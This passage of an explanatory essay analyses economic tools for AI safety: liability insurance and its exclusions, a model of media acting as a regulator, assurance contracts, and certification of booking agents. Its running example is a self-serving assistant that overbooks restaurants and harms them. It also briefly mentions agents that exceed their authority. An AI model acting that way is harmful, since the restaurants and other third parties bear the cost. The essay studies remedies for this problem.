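Requiring developers to carry insurance would help victims get paid. It would also encourage care if insurers charged careful developers less. If everyone paid the same premium, an insured developer would have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

The largest developers may be unable to buy enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of possible claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers broadly lack the capacity to cover model developers. According to aicentral, he also said they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But if thousands of businesses use the same faulty model, they could all make claims at once.

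Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover some AI mistakes because they didn't mention AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers are now removing this cover, including with standard US clauses available since January 2026. Jergler's (2026) *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* lists three clauses for generative AI. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for a company's products and completed work. A lawyer Jergler interviewed has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these clauses.

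Specialist policies fill some of the gap. The terms below come from two announcements, Armilla AI (2026) and AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), and two articles, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* and National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

| Policy | What it covers | Terms |
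|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Accuracy below an agreed level, or discriminatory outputs | Works as a performance warranty |
| Armilla AI | Others' losses from model errors, harmful outputs and agents' wrong decisions, and some regulatory fines | Up to $25 million per organisation, with an independent certification included |
| AIUC-backed policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents | Agents' mistakes, such as giving a customer wrong information | Agents must first pass AIUC-1, with over 5,000 simulations |
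| Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US firms | Agents that exceed their authority or expose data, and claims of discrimination, injury or property damage | Available from 1 January 2027 |

If insurers require a certificate as a condition of cover, developers have a private reason to pass the tests. But liability insurance prices only the harms that victims can claim for, so it adds nothing to the cost of Assistant A if restaurants can't or don't claim. Excluding a harm from cover can also encourage care, because the company then has to pay for that harm itself, though the victims bear the loss if it can't afford to.

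### Bad publicity

Bad publicity informs users and discourages developers from cutting corners, because they can lose customers even if nobody goes to court. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow media reports. Reliable media investigate and are right 90 per cent of the time in the main example, but following them reduces the user's payoff by 0.1. Following unreliable media doesn't reduce the payoff, but their reports are no more accurate than a coin toss.

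A developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. With these numbers, its average earnings per user are:

| User | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follows reliable media | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Follows unreliable media | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Adopts nothing | −0.10 | 0 |

Safety pays only against users who follow reliable media. If all the others adopt everything, at least 31 per cent of users have to follow reliable media for safety to be more profitable. More generally, if *q* is the chance that a report is right, *b* what a developer earns from an adoption and *c* the cost of safety, the share who follow reliable media must exceed

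*c*/((2*q* − 1)*b*).

If reports are right less than 62.5 per cent of the time, the required share is above 100 per cent, so no number of readers is enough.

Readers, like users who pay to check products themselves, stop paying for good reporting once most products are safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, so this happens when more than about 82 per cent of developers are safe. Developers then start cutting corners again, and in the simulations this cycle could continue indefinitely. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried almost 1.2 million starting points, and 38.6 per cent ended with no safe products and no users. Safe development also broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25 or good information more than about 0.35.

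These results describe an invented population, and the model covers only harm to a product's own users. If an assistant harms strangers, publicity would have to work through users who care about them, as some who left ChatGPT seem to have done, or through employees, business partners and regulators.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a case in which publicity helped people who weren't acting as customers. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from disparaging the company after the news site Vox reported on them. Journalists may do less about the kind of harm that Assistant A causes, because thousands of empty tables in different restaurants make a less clear story than one documented contract.

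### Switching only if enough others do

Conditional cooperators might use a considerate assistant if they knew that enough others would too. An *assurance contract* binds its signers only if enough people sign. Many crowdfunding campaigns charge backers only if the project reaches its target. Similarly, the Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, had joined.

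For the 100 users, it could work like this:

1. An organiser announces how many people must sign, and by when.
2. Each person who signs pays a deposit.
3. If too few sign, the organiser returns the deposits and nobody has to switch.
4. If enough sign, they all switch, and anyone who breaks the agreement loses their deposit.

The organiser should require at least 41 signatures, because each signatory gives up 4 and gets back 0.10 for every person who switches. If the contract requires all 100, each user gains 6 if everyone signs and loses nothing if someone refuses. But a single refusal stops the plan. Even if each user is 99 per cent likely to sign, the chance that all 100 do is only about 37 per cent.

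A contract that requires 60 signatures can still take effect after 40 refusals, but it allows free riding again. If 60 other people sign, a user gets 6 by refusing and only 2.10 by signing. If exactly 59 others sign, the user gets 2 by signing and nothing by refusing. A selfish user will therefore sign only if they think exactly 59 others signing is at least about twice as likely as 60 or more signing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has proposed paying signatories a bonus if the contract fails. This gives people a reason to sign even if they expect it to fail, but someone has to risk paying the bonuses.

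Once the contract is in force, each signatory could still gain 3.90 by secretly going back to the self-serving assistant. An organiser can't easily see which assistant someone uses or how they have set it up, whereas a crowdfunding site can check whether a backer has paid. If the organiser catches only one breach in ten, the deposit, like a legal penalty, has to be ten times as large to deter cheating, and far fewer people would be willing to pay it.

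Frontier AI companies might be easier to check, because there are few of them and they need large data centres. Their pledges to match each other are similarly conditional, but a company that breaks its pledge loses no deposit.

### Agents that refuse to deal with other agents

Considerate assistants could also protect their users by refusing to deal with agents that aren't under similar constraints. This would reassure people who cooperate only if others do, and it would make a self-serving assistant less useful to free riders. In Ao and Wu's model, though, it works reliably only when such refusal is already common.

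Restaurants could do something similar by refusing bookings from agents that lack a certificate. Suppose the self-serving assistant is worth 20 a year to its user and the considerate one 16, and that an assistant loses value in proportion to the share of restaurants that refuse it. Once more than a fifth of restaurants refuse the self-serving assistant, the considerate one is the better choice for the user. A busy restaurant has its own reason to refuse, since it can fill the table with someone more likely to come, but a half-empty one would probably take the booking despite the risk of a no-show.

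The restaurant has to know what kind of agent it is dealing with. Ao and Wu note that the Agent2Agent protocol's "Agent Card" lists an agent's provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The security requirements cover how other systems can connect safely, not whether the agent treats people fairly. A provider can also sign the card digitally to show that it is genuine and unaltered.

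But the provider writes the card's description of the agent, and the card doesn't certify that the agent will refuse to overbook, that its user hasn't told it to overbook, or that the version on the card is the one running. To do so, the card would need an independent tester's certificate for the exact version and settings, and technical proof that the agent is using them.

Even if each certified agent books only one table, a user could run four of them under different names and abandon three of the bookings. To prevent this, restaurants would need a way to tell that all four agents act for the same person, and diners might not want restaurants to share that information.
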